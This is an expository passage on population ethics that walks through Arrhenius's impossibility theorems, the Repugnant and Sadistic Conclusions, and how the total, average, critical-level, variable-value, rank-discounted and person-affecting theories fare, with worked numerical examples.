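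- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better. It is hard to see how welfare could matter at all if this were false.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit, however badly off that person is. For Thomas, a slight benefit is something like the pleasure of eating one more gram of chocolate. Anyone who rejects the condition thinks that such a benefit can matter more than transforming any number of lives.
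- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss to one person makes things no worse if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. (The welfare of any bystanders must lie between the highest and lowest levels involved.) This appeals to anyone who cares about either total welfare or equality.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives instead would be at least as good. This is much weaker than rejecting the Sadistic Conclusion, since it allows that adding one slightly bad life might be better than adding a billion dull ones.
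- **Weak Quality Addition:** for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living. This expresses the thought that a multitude of dull lives can't always make up for horrible suffering and the loss of excellent lives.

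Apart from Egalitarian Dominance, each condition requires only that some number be large enough, so people who disagree about whether it takes a thousand lives or a trillion can all accept the condition. The proof therefore has to work whatever the numbers are.

### From one person to many

Non-Elitism applies when one person's welfare falls by one point. Arrhenius's first lemma, which Thomas calls Inequality-Averse Addition, extends it to any number of people and a fall of any size.

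Suppose ten worse-off people are always enough to justify a one-point loss. One person is at level 4 and everyone else is at level 1. By Non-Elitism, it is no worse if that person falls to level 3 and ten others rise to join them. For these 11 people to fall to level 2, each needs another ten people to rise from level 1, which makes 110 more. So one person's fall from 4 to 2 requires 120 people to gain a point. Each further step multiplies the size of the group by 11, and a fall from 100 to 2 requires a number of people with 103 digits. This is absurdly large but finite, which is all the proof needs. (It does assume that slight steps lead from any level to any other.)

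The second lemma, Sufficient Tradeoffs, extends Non-Extreme Priority in the same way. Suppose everyone is at level 3, and that lifting a thousand people to level 100 is always enough to justify a one-point loss to someone else. Lowering one person to −97 takes 100 one-point losses, each justified by lifting another thousand people, so 100,000 excellent lives make up for one terrible life, and ten million make up for a hundred. A world with 10 million people at level 100 and a hundred people at −97 is therefore at least as good as one where all 10,000,100 live at level 3.

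Some people will want to reject the lemma, because it implies that great benefits to many people can justify terrible lives for a few. The argument for it uses the same kind of small steps that led from torture to headaches, but the benefits are much larger than relief from a headache, since each of the ten million people gains nearly everything that makes a life excellent. Those who reject the lemma still have to reject one of the steps that lead to it.

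### The contradiction

Weak Quality Addition only compares excellent lives with additions that include some terrible lives. The third lemma removes the terrible lives from the comparison. Its proof starts by adding 10 million excellent lives to any existing population. Weak Quality Addition then implies that adding some further number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a hundred terrible lives and any number of lives at level 3. Sufficient Tradeoffs implies that the 10 million excellent lives and the hundred terrible ones are together at least as good as the same total number of lives at level 3. So for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any sufficiently large number of lives at level 3. Arrhenius calls this Restricted Quality Addition.

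Thomas found a mistake at this point in the original proof. Arrhenius's condition lets the number and badness of the terrible lives depend on the population that already exists. The proof then adds excellent lives to make up for the terrible ones, which changes the existing population. For this larger population, the condition might require more terrible lives or worse ones, which would require still more excellent lives, and so on without end. Thomas's repair, in effect, sets the number and badness of the terrible lives in advance, so that they are the same for every existing population. This makes the condition slightly stronger. He thinks rejecting the repaired condition would be nearly as repugnant as rejecting the original, though he admits that the difference between them is hard to grasp.

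The rest of the proof is a chain of five worlds. Suppose that a hundred people at level −97 are enough for Weak Non-Sadism, and that a million excellent lives are enough for Restricted Quality Addition if 10,000,100 people already live at level 3. Q stands for an enormous number.

| World | Excellent lives | Terrible lives | Lives barely worth living | Reason it is at least as good as the world above |
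|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | None | 10,000,100 at level 3 | |
| 2 | 11 million | 100 | None | Sufficient Tradeoffs |
| 3 | 11 million | None | Q at level 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 4 | None | None | 11 million + Q at level 2 | Inequality-Averse Addition |
| 5 | None | None | 11 million + Q at level 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |

Egalitarian Dominance makes world 5 better than world 4, so by transitivity it is also better than world 1. Both world 1 and world 5 include 10,000,100 people at level 3. World 1 also has a million excellent lives, while world 5 has an enormous number of additional lives at level 3. Restricted Quality Addition therefore implies that world 1 is at least as good as world 5, which contradicts the conclusion that world 5 is better.

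The proof does not assume that the ranking is complete. Arrhenius's conditions directly require one world to be at least as good as another, so a ranking that leaves two such worlds incomparable breaks a condition. Parfit's argument, by contrast, needs completeness to get from "not worse" to "at least as good".

Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 did need completeness. It concerns rankings that avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. Such rankings exist. One is the maximin rule, which looks only at the worst-off person, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) describes a class of orderings that do so while keeping the standard axioms of population economics. But by the theorem of 2000, any complete ranking that avoids both conclusions must have some other unwelcome feature:

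- It denies that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.
- It holds that adding some badly off people would be bad, but that adding more people who are even worse off would not be at least as bad.
- It sometimes prefers an unequal population to an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.
- It does not let any number of excellent lives make up for one slightly bad life.

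Maximin has the last of these features. It ranks a world with no bad lives above a world with one slightly bad life, even if billions of people have dull lives in the first and excellent lives in the second.

### Is it enough to accept the Repugnant Conclusion?

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion lets us escape most impossibility theorems in population ethics, but not Arrhenius's sixth, because its condition against repugnance is weaker. Anyone who keeps the theorem's other four conditions must also accept that adding terrible lives, along with enough dull ones, can be better than adding excellent lives.

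Total utilitarianism, the view that the better population is the one with more total welfare, implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A million people at level 100 have a total welfare of 100 million. A million people at −97 and 66 million people with dull lives at level 3 have a total of 101 million, so the second population is better on this view. Giving suffering more weight than happiness doesn't avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much, it takes 357 million dull lives instead of 66 million. To avoid the conclusion altogether, one must hold that no number of dull lives could make up for some amount of suffering.

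That is hard to combine with the principles about trade-offs between people. Suppose everyone in a vast population lives at level 2. By Sufficient Tradeoffs, it is no worse if some people fall to −97 while many more rise to 100. It is also no worse if the people at 100 then fall to 3 while a much larger number rise from 2 to 3, provided Non-Elitism holds however well or badly off the unaffected people are. The resulting population, with a few terrible lives and everyone else at 3, is therefore at least as good as the original. So if the original was better than a world of excellent lives, this one is too.

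Anyone who accepts these principles and the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Those who find the second conclusion much worse than the first should suspect the principles, which are about who gains and who loses within a population of fixed size, because the difference between the conclusions doesn't come from adding people.

If the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is as suspect as *In Defence of Repugnance* argues, the intuition against the Very Repugnant Conclusion is somewhat suspect too, because the number of dull lives is just as hard to picture. But a terrible life is easy to picture, and a planner who accepts the Very Repugnant Conclusion would have to choose a world with a million terrible lives and a vast number of dull ones over a world where everybody flourishes. The theorem cannot settle whether our intuition about that choice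 is wrong because the numbers are so large.

### Terrible lives on their own

Weak Non-Sadism, one of the five conditions, is less plausible than it looks, because people who reject Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have a reason to reject it too. They believe that adding enough lives at level 1 to a world of a trillion excellent lives would make that world worse than Z, a world of lives barely worth living. If we add a hundred terrible lives instead, there are still ten billion excellent lives for every terrible one, so the world may well be no worse than Z. In that case, adding the terrible lives is not worse than adding the lives at level 1, and may be better. The same argument applies to any number of terrible lives if the population has enough excellent ones.

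A later theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, avoids this weakness. It replaces Weak Non-Sadism with the claim that a large enough group of terrible lives, existing alone, is worse than any population in which every life is good. People can accept this claim whatever they think about adding dull lives to excellent ones. But the theorem also uses a stronger condition against repugnance. For some fixed numbers of excellent and terrible lives, adding the excellent lives must be better than adding the terrible lives and any number of dull ones, whoever else exists.

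With the trade-off principles in a form that covers all bystanders, the contradiction takes four steps:

1. Start with a population in which everyone is at level 2. Let a relatively small group fall to −98 while everyone else rises to level 3. By the trade-off principles, this is better if enough people rise.
2. Replace everyone at level 3, and some of the people at −98, with a fixed number of excellent lives. By the condition against repugnance, this is better.
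3. Let the people with excellent lives fall to −97 while the remaining people at −98, who greatly outnumber them, rise to −97. By Non-Elitism, this is better.
4. Now everyone has a terrible life. Replace them with the original population, in which every life was good. This is better too.

Four improvements have led back to the original population. The proof assumes only that a series of improvements can't form a cycle, so it doesn't require transitivity.

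So even someone who rejects Mere Addition and everything that resembles it must also reject either a principle about trade-offs between people or the stronger condition against repugnance. The second option is less objectionable than it sounds for a planner who ranks populations by average welfare, because such a planner still never prefers a world of dull lives to a world of excellent ones when nobody else exists. But suppose that a trillion aliens live at level 1 in some unreachable part of the universe. Adding a million excellent human lives would raise the average only to about 1.0001, whereas adding enough lives at level 3 would bring it close to 3, even if some terrible lives came with them. The planner must then prefer the dull future for humanity, although the choice makes no difference to the aliens. Many people will find this as repugnant as the original conclusion, but someone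 could accept it and still reject the original.

### Liberty, fairness and knowledge

All these conditions concern welfare, but most people also value other things. A free society with less welfare may be better than an unfree one with more, or the two may be incomparable because there is no way to weigh liberty against welfare. People may also reject Egalitarian Dominance if everyone in the better-off population is a wrongdoer who deserves less.

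Arrhenius replies that the conditions need only apply when other things are equal. The worlds in the proof can have the same liberties, equally fair institutions and the same knowledge, and none needs to contain wrongdoers. Someone who values liberty still has to rank these worlds, and since they don't differ in liberty, valuing it provides no reason to rank them differently or leave them unranked. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore hold that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory that gives some weight to welfare, including those that also give weight to other things. Cato, Harada and Oshitani prove two impossibility results that extend the problem to many deontologists, who deny that we must always do whatever produces the most welfare.

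It may not always be possible to hold other values fixed. Equality of welfare, for example, depends on the welfare levels, but this doesn't help much because several of the conditions already favour equality. Culture and knowledge are more promising examples. Parfit described the lives in Z as consisting of muzak and potatoes, and perhaps a world of such lives couldn't have the science or music of a world of excellent ones. If so, the two worlds are never equal in other respects, and conditions that require them to be equal in those respects don't apply.

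A different theorem covers this case. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, supposes that a planner weighs total welfare against values such as culture and dignity, and proves that no such ranking can satisfy four axioms:

- **Universal domain:** the planner can rank all outcomes.
- **Value of total utility:** more total welfare makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
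- **Value pluralism:** no single value can outweigh all the others whatever their levels, however much of it there is.
- **Nonvanishing value:** a large addition to one value never becomes negligible, however much of it there already is.

Suppose culture and dignity stay at a low level while total welfare keeps increasing. Value pluralism requires the overall score to stay below some ceiling, because otherwise welfare would eventually outweigh everything else. But if the score keeps rising without passing a ceiling, its increases must shrink towards zero, which violates nonvanishing value.

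Suppose a total welfare of U is worth 100 × U / (U + 1 billion) points. A billion units of welfare are then worth 50 points, and a trillion are worth about 99.9. Beyond a trillion units, no amount of extra welfare can add another 0.1 points, so a loss of 0.1 points in culture outweighs any further gain in welfare, even one that would transform the lives of everyone alive.

The two axioms nearly contradict each other, since one requires a ceiling and the other rules it out. Cowen considers nonvanishing value the weakest of the four. Dropping it means that one value stops mattering in some situations, while dropping pluralism lets one value make all the others irrelevant. He is harsher about giving up universal domain, calling that "a surrender, not a solution".

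But in a later paper, *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, Cowen (2001) objects that if we discovered enough people on other planets, a ceiling would make all the lives on Earth worth almost nothing. Limiting the ceiling to the welfare of additional people doesn't remove the problem either, because similar cases arise with people who already exist. In one of Cowen's examples, everyone on Earth is about to die of a disease. Dialysis would give them all thirty more years, but at such expense that their lives would be barely worth living. A cure would give two billion people thirty healthy and happy years, and everyone else would die. If the population is large enough, dialysis produces more welfare. In another example, one person can have either two hundred years of profound happiness or aeons of muzak and potatoes.

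Cowen compares the result to Arrow's theorem. Comparing people's welfare prevents any one person from becoming a dictator, but then a single value, total welfare, can determine the ranking alone, as a dictator would. In the 2001 paper, he proposes comparing only populations below some maximum size, which could be very large. With a maximum of a trillion trillion people, the proof of Arrhenius's theorem would not work with the figures used above, because it would need a population with more than a hundred digits. But a total utilitarian would still prefer a million terrible lives and 66 million dull ones to a million excellent lives, because the larger of those populations has only 67 million people.

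## Which unwelcome verdict does each theory accept?

Every theory that ranks all populations breaks at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, but theories differ in which ones they break. To compare them, suppose ten people exist, all at level 100 on the same scale as before.

### Total, average and critical-level views

On the total view, a world of 2,000 people at level 1 is better than the ten, because it has twice as much welfare. So the Repugnant Conclusion can arise without astronomical numbers. The view likewise implies that 1,001 people at level −1, whose lives are only just worse than neutral, make a worse world than ten people at −100.

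On the average view, the ten excellent lives are better. But suppose we must add either twenty people at level 50 or one person at −50. The twenty good lives bring the average down to 66.7, while the bad life brings it down only to 86.4, so on this view it is better to add the bad life. Arrhenius gave the name "Sadistic Conclusion" to the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. On the average view, adding a terrible life can even be an improvement. If ten people live at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average to about −99.

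In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a critical level c. In its simplest form, their theory ranks populations by the sum of (u − c), where u is each person's welfare. If c is 5, the ten people score 950, and no number of people at level 5 or below can score higher. However, 951 people at level 6 score 951, so their world is better. The critical level also makes some good lives count against a world. Adding one person at −50 lowers the score by 55, while adding a hundred people at level 4 lowers it by 100, so by this measure it is better to add the person at −50.

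This version of the Sadistic Conclusion is harsher than the average view's, because it also applies when nobody else exists. Ten people at −100 score −1,050, and 1,051 people at level 4 score −1,051. A world where everyone suffers terribly is then better than one where everyone has a life worth living, which the average view never implies.

### Making numbers or rank count for less

Other theories try to combine the strengths of the total and average views. The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed variable-value theories, which multiply average welfare by a function f(n) of the number of people. This function rises with n but stays below a ceiling, so extra people matter a lot in a small population and very little in a large one. Suppose f(n) = 100n / (n + 100). The ten people then score about 909, whereas any number of people at level 1 score less than 100. But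 adding a thousand people at level 1 to the original ten lowers the score to about 180, while adding one person at −50 lowers it only to about 856, so the theory prefers adding the person at −50.

The choice of ceiling matters too. If f(n) is 1,000n / (n + 1,000), the ten people at level 100 score about 990, and any population of more than 100,000 people at level 1 is better. Eleven people at level 100 would be better than any number of people at level 1. It is hard to see why one extra person should make that difference.

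Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed in 2014, extends the geometric Gini ordering to populations of different sizes. Its formula is

V = βu₁ + β²u₂ + β³u₃ + …,

where u₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, u₂ that of the next worst off, and so on, and β is between 0 and 1. (The full theory also allows a transformation of welfare, left out here.) If β is 0.9, the ten people score 586, and no number of people at level 1 can score more than 9. But a newcomer who is worse off than the rest takes the largest weight and reduces everyone else's. Adding someone at level 60, who has a good life, therefore lowers the score to 582. Adding one person at −50 lowers it to 483, and adding ten people at level 1 lowers it to 210, so the theory also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

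### Counting only effects on people

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. On a common version, an outcome can be better for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes, so adding happy people is neutral. Many who find this attractive accept only an asymmetric version, on which creating happy people is neutral but creating miserable people is bad.

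In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argue that neutrality leads to a contradiction if all outcomes are comparable. Suppose we can add Eve to a population of ten, at either level 1 or level 99. If adding her is neutral either way, both larger worlds are exactly as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But the world where Eve is at 99 is clearly better, especially for Eve. One response is that the larger worlds are incomparable with the original, which gives up completeness.

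The strict version also has the odd result that a world of ten people at level 100 is no better than a world of ten different people at level 1. Nobody exists in both worlds, so neither is better for anyone.

Some philosophers instead turn the idea into a rule for choosing. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes a rule that forbids adding people if the single best option for those who will exist anyway adds no one. This rule would forbid lowering the welfare of each of the original ten by one point so that a million more people could live alongside them at level 99.

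| Theory | What it ranks by | Unwelcome verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of welfare | 2,000 people at 1 are better than ten at 100 |
| Average | Average welfare | Adding one person at −50 is better than adding twenty at 50 |
| Critical level of 5 | Sum of welfare, less 5 for each person | 951 people at 6 are better than ten at 100; adding one person at −50 is better than adding a hundred at 4 |
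| Variable value (ceiling of 100) | Average welfare times f(n) | Adding one person at −50 is better than adding a thousand at 1 |
| Rank-discounted (β = 0.9) | Sum of welfare, with less weight for each better-off person | Adding one person at −50 is better than adding ten at 1 |
| Person-affecting rule | First, the welfare of people who will exist anyway | Ten people at 100 may not drop to 99 so that a million others can live at 99 |

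### Avoiding both conclusions at once

Four of these theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in its original form, but all four imply the Sadistic Conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* gives a formula that avoids both by adding two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product of n people's welfare levels), and it becomes zero if anyone's life is neutral or bad.

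Suppose the first number is 100T / (T + 1,000), where T is total welfare. The original ten people then score 50 + 100 = 150. A population at level 1 always scores less than 101, so it is never better than the original ten, however large it is. Adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones, because bad lives lower the total and reduce the geometric mean to zero.

But adding one neutral life, at level 0, has the same effect. The score falls from 150 to 50, and no benefit to the other ten people can make up for it, because the first number alone can never exceed 100. Sakamoto finds this unacceptable, since one such person would ruin a galactic utopia of trillions. A second formula avoids the problem by ranking populations first by their bad lives and only then by their good ones, but it implies that no amount of happiness can make up for one more slightly bad life.

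A theorem in the same paper shows why some such flaw is unavoidable. Suppose a ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, never jumps when welfare changes by a tiny amount, and lets large enough gains to the original ten make up for one extra neutral life. Suppose raising them to level 200 is enough. Because the ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one life slightly above neutral can't be worse than adding a million slightly below it, and adding a million slightly above can't be worse than adding one slightly below. As all these lives approach neutral, the absence of jumps means that adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding a million. So ten people at 200 and a million at level 0 are together at least as good as the original ten. If the ranking also favours equality, sharing the welfare out equally makes things no worse and leaves everyone at about 0.002. Adding more neutral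 lives brings that level as close to zero as one likes, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again.

Both conclusions also have weaker forms that are harder to avoid. The Weak Repugnant Conclusion says that there is a fixed welfare level at which enough people would be better than any other population, however excellent its lives. The critical-level theory implies this for level 6 in the example. The Weak Sadistic Conclusion says that adding one group can be better than adding another, even though the second group would be better on its own. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* proves that no ranking avoids both weak forms if it meets four requirements: it changes smoothly with welfare, favours equality, counts every gain that makes nobody worse off as an improvement, and includes at least one case where adding a person leaves the world's value unchanged.

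The weak forms are less clearly repugnant than the originals. If the fixed level is high enough to be a very happy life, most people would accept that enough such lives are better than any smaller population. But a high critical level has a different unwelcome implication. If it is 50, one person at level 50 is better than a trillion people at 49.

### Adding a background population

The average view favours dull lives over excellent ones when a trillion aliens live at level 1, but it can also do so with a much smaller background population. Suppose a thousand people already live at level −10, and we can add either ten people at 100 or 500 people at 1. Adding the ten excellent lives would raise the average to −8.9, while adding the 500 dull ones would raise it to −6.3. The average view therefore favours the dull lives, as does the variable-value theory with either ceiling. The total view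 favours the excellent lives, although it has the worst reputation for preferring dull ones.

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that such cases arise for a wide range of theories. They argue that economists and philosophers have defined the Repugnant Conclusion too narrowly by leaving out people whom the choice doesn't affect. Every real choice has such people in the background, including everyone who has already died. Their main theorem covers complete rankings that meet two conditions. First, a small group makes almost no difference to the value of a large enough population in which everyone else is equally well off. Second, the ranking either places populations of equally good lives above populations of equally bad ones, or places one population of equally good lives above another if it is both larger and better off. Every such ranking implies the Very Repugnant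 Conclusion for some background population.

The proof relies on a large existing population. If enough people already live at level 0.5, adding ten excellent lives makes so little difference that the result is worse than a world of the same size with everyone at 0.6. If we instead add a few terrible lives and an enormous number of dull lives at level 1, the result is better than a world of that larger size with everyone at 0.9, which is better than the smaller world at 0.6. So adding the terrible and dull lives is better than adding the excellent ones.

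The theorem covers the total, average and variable-value views, but not the critical-level and rank-discounted theories. To include those, Spears and Budolfson broaden the conclusion so that it also counts tiny benefits to people who exist anyway. Even the maximin rule implies this extended conclusion. If the worst-off person alive has a welfare level of −51, maximin favours raising that person by one point and adding ten people at −50 over adding ten people at 100. Spears and Budolfson know of no theory defended in population economics that avoids the extended conclusion.

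They infer that such verdicts can't be so repugnant, since it is not credible that every ranking is repugnant. They argue convincingly that a verdict shared by every theory gives no reason to choose one theory over another. But theories can share a kind of verdict and still differ in how often they imply it. The total view ranks a vast dull world above an excellent one even when nobody else exists, while the average view does so only given certain background populations. Someone could also accept the theorem and conclude instead that every complete ranking really does have repugnant implications. To decide whether people could live with these verdicts, we have to examine the verdicts themselves.

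### In defence of the Repugnant Conclusion

Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is among the best candidates for revision of all the conflicting intuitions. He claims that four lines of argument support the conclusion, that the case against it rests only on intuition, and that the theories designed to avoid it have even less intuitive consequences. The table offers some support for the last claim, since several of its theories imply that adding one miserable person is better than adding many people with good lives. Torbjörn Tännsjö also defends the conclusion, by repeating the kind of step that Dominance Addition allows.

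Another defence concerns what a life barely worth living is like. *The repugnant conclusion is not a problem for the total view* presents the claim that most people whose basic needs are met have lives worth living on balance, but that even the luckiest rarely rise far above that level. In that case, the vast population consists of people much like us, and its world looks nothing like a concentration camp. The essay concedes that this doesn't prove the vast population better, since the conclusion could be false and our biases could just be making it look worse than it is.

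This defence makes the total view's matching verdict about suffering harder to accept. If ordinary lives are only just above neutral, lives slightly below neutral must be nearly ordinary too. Yet the total view implies that 1,001 such lives are worse than ten lives of extreme suffering.

Many specialists no longer think a theory has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists state that a theory can be adequate without avoiding it. The signatories include Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, but also Ng, Asheim and Zuber, who devised theories that avoid it in its original form. Some of the 29 think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but would not be troubled if it were, and some doubt that it makes sense. Because they chose to sign, their number doesn't show what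 share of specialists agree.

### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested ordinary people's judgments in nine experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. In one experiment, 461 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at level 100 with larger civilisations at lower levels, or did the same for unhappy civilisations. The researchers told half of them to answer from the gut and the other half to think long and hard. Answers ran from 1 (the smaller civilisation is definitely better) to 7 (the larger one is), with 4 meaning equally good. For happy civilisations, the average answers were:

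| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

People were willing to trade some quality of life for a larger population, but only up to a point. Making the population at level 50 ten thousand times larger hardly changed their answers. None of the experiments included a vast population at level 1, but Caviola and colleagues think it likely that people would prefer the smaller, happier population there too. That seems a safe guess, given that participants resisted a billion lives at level 50.

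However, the same people might reject the alternatives. In another experiment, some of the 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that contained those people and another 1,000 at −90. On average they preferred the second, as the average view implies, although it only added a thousand lives close to the worst suffering imaginable. Reflection weakened this preference but did not reverse it. When the researchers asked the same group in general terms whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, they said it is bad.

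Participants did not share the intuition of neutrality either. In an experiment with 369 people, those who imagined adding one extremely happy person to an empty world rated the change 5.6 on average, where 4 means neither better nor worse. Those who imagined adding an extremely unhappy person rated the change 2.4 on average, so participants saw the first change as about as good as the second was bad.

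Some of these answers may reflect confusion about the scale. In the experiment with civilisations of different sizes, the researchers recruited 622 people and excluded 159 for misunderstanding level 0, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Anyone who makes that mistake will picture a life at level 1 as miserable, which is what defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion suspect people do. But the results followed the same pattern when these people were included, so the confusion doesn't explain the preference for smaller, happier populations. A more serious limitation is that telling people to think hard doesn't teach them the arguments. The experiments are therefore good evidence about first reactions, but weak evidence about which verdicts people would still reject after careful thought.

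### Do the theorems undermine moral judgment?

If intuitions this strong contradict each other, perhaps we shouldn't trust any moral intuition. Arrhenius raises this worry about his own theorems, because the beliefs behind his conditions are as carefully considered as moral beliefs can be, and at least one of them is false. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares the worry to discovering that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, which would leave us not knowing what arithmetic to trust.

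Moberger compares population ethics to a lottery. If a lottery has a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though these beliefs can't all be true. This doesn't make us bad at judging lottery tickets, because we knew each belief might be wrong. We also had reason to doubt some of Arrhenius's conditions, since total utilitarians reject one and average utilitarians another, and neither group is obviously mistaken. Moreover, the conditions are claims about all possible populations. One of them could be nearly true and fail only in strange cases, as Newton's mechanics does, while our judgments about particular populations remain sound. For instance, we can still confidently compare Sweden today with Sweden during the Black Death.

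Moberger also points out that philosophy is full of plausible claims that can't all be true, such as those that make up the problem of free will. Few philosophers conclude from this that their judgment is worthless.

This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it helps less if you have to write down a complete ranking. We can hold a trillion reasonable beliefs about lottery tickets without saying which one is false, but a complete ranking has to include a verdict on every pair of populations, including the strange cases where a nearly true principle fails.

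## Can one of the theorems' assumptions be given up?

Besides its five conditions, Arrhenius's theorem assumes that small steps lead from any welfare level to any other, that "at least as good as" is transitive, that each choice leads to a known population, and that every population is finite. If one of these assumptions is false, a ranking might satisfy all five conditions.

### A gap between levels of welfare

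The proof lowers people from level 100 to level 2 through a series of slight losses, so it needs Finite Fine-Grainedness, the assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. Carlson (2015) argues in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that this is far from obvious. Parfit thought that each day of an endless life of muzak and potatoes would have some constant value, but that no number of such days could be as good as a century of ecstasy. Carlson's own example starts with a life that consists of one second of mild pleasure. A life with two such seconds is slightly better, and so on. If a finite number of these steps could bridge every difference in welfare, enough seconds of mild pleasure would be better than the best life anyone can imagine.

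Carlson shows what follows if they can't by giving each life two numbers, h for higher goods (perhaps autonomy or meaning) and l for lower ones (perhaps simple pleasures). The life with more h is always better, and l only breaks ties. A difference between two lives is slight only if they have the same h. The same rule ranks populations by their total h, then by their total l. Suppose an excellent life scores (10, 0), a terrible life scores (−10, 0), and lives barely worth living score between (0, 1) and (0, 3). This ranking is complete and satisfies all five conditions.

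| Condition | Why the two-part score satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If everyone in one population is better off than anyone in another of the same size, the total is higher too. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Lifting one person from a dull life to an excellent one adds 10 to h, while a slight benefit to someone else adds only to l. |
| Non-Elitism | A slight loss costs one person some l. Everyone who rises to that person's new level gains h or l, so enough of them make up for the loss. |
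| Weak Non-Sadism | Adding a good life always raises the total, and adding a bad life always lowers it. |
| Weak Quality Addition | Excellent lives raise the total of h. Terrible lives lower it, and dull lives can't make up for that because they add only to l. |

The chain of five worlds that proves the theorem fails under this ranking only at the step from world 3 to world 4. In that step, 11 million people fall from excellent lives to level 2, while a vast number of others rise from level 1 to level 2. The total of h drops from 110 million to zero. Non-Elitism would justify this exchange only if the fall were made up of slight losses, and on Carlson's view it isn't.

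The earlier example of lexical priority, which ranked safety above comfort, didn't avoid the cycle of A, B and C this way, because each life in those worlds still had a single welfare number. With two numbers per life, the equal world C no longer has more total welfare than B, so Non-Anti-Egalitarianism doesn't apply.

In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley imagines a wonderful life made worse by a series of tiny changes, such as one more second of pain, until it is barely worth living. At some point in the series, h must fall to zero. The drawback is that a single life just before that point is then better than any number of lives just after it, even if the two kinds of life differ by only a second of pain.

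Defenders of lexical views reply that a small change in what happens can greatly change welfare. Carlson suggests that an excellent life may need several kinds of good together, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom. A life that lacks one kind can always improve a little by having more of the others, but it becomes excellent only when it gains the missing kind, which needn't be a slight improvement. This is a plausible account of what makes lives excellent, but it is less plausible that one second determines whether a life has any freedom in it. Thornley thinks that calling the loss large only hides the difficulty.

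Another reply is that a large enough number of the slightly worse lives is incomparable with the better life, not worse than it. But incomparability usually ends when one option improves enough. For example, if two jobs pay the same, the one with an extra minute of work a week is worse. A pay rise might make the two jobs incomparable, and a big enough rise makes the longer job better. On a lexical view, however, no number of the slightly worse lives is big enough to be better than the better life.

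Thornley argues that the total view has a similar problem. If we keep adding seconds of pain to a turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, the life eventually becomes bad. On the total view, one such life that is still barely good is better than any number that are barely bad. The parallel is only partial, because nobody expects a large number of bad lives to add up to something good, whereas on the lexical view the lives on both sides of the gap are good and each additional one improves the world.

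The two-part score also has a problem with slightly bad lives. One excellent life and a trillion lives slightly worse than neutral, at (0, −1) each, add up to (10, −1 trillion), which ranks above a world with nobody in it. Carlson admits that the simple model, in which the smallest amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one, is perhaps not very plausible. But it proves that a complete ranking can meet all five of Arrhenius's conditions, though such a ranking can still give repugnant verdicts.

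### Letting "better than" go in a circle

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels respond to paradoxes of this kind by denying transitivity. Temkin argues that the considerations relevant to comparing two worlds may depend on which two they are. In Parfit's mere addition paradox, the inequality in A+ doesn't make it worse than A, because it comes only from adding people with good lives. But the same inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with B, where the same number of people live as equals. When we compare A with B, inequality is irrelevant and the lower quality of life in B seems decisive. If each verdict rests on different considerations, there is no reason to expect the three to satisfy transitivity.

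Rachels argues from experiences within one life, so doubts about the value of adding people don't apply. Each time a pleasure is made slightly less intense but much longer, the result seems better. Yet a year of ecstasy seems better than any length of barely noticeable pleasure. He thinks we should keep all these judgments and give up the assumption that makes them inconsistent, which is that "better than" is transitive.

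In the best-known reply, John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "taller than". Someone who says that A is taller than B, B than C, and C than A has misunderstood "taller". Temkin can answer that this begs the question, since height is a single quantity and he denies that goodness is one. But if we gave up transitivity, we could no longer infer from two comparisons which of three options is best, and people reason this way about nearly every choice with more than two options.

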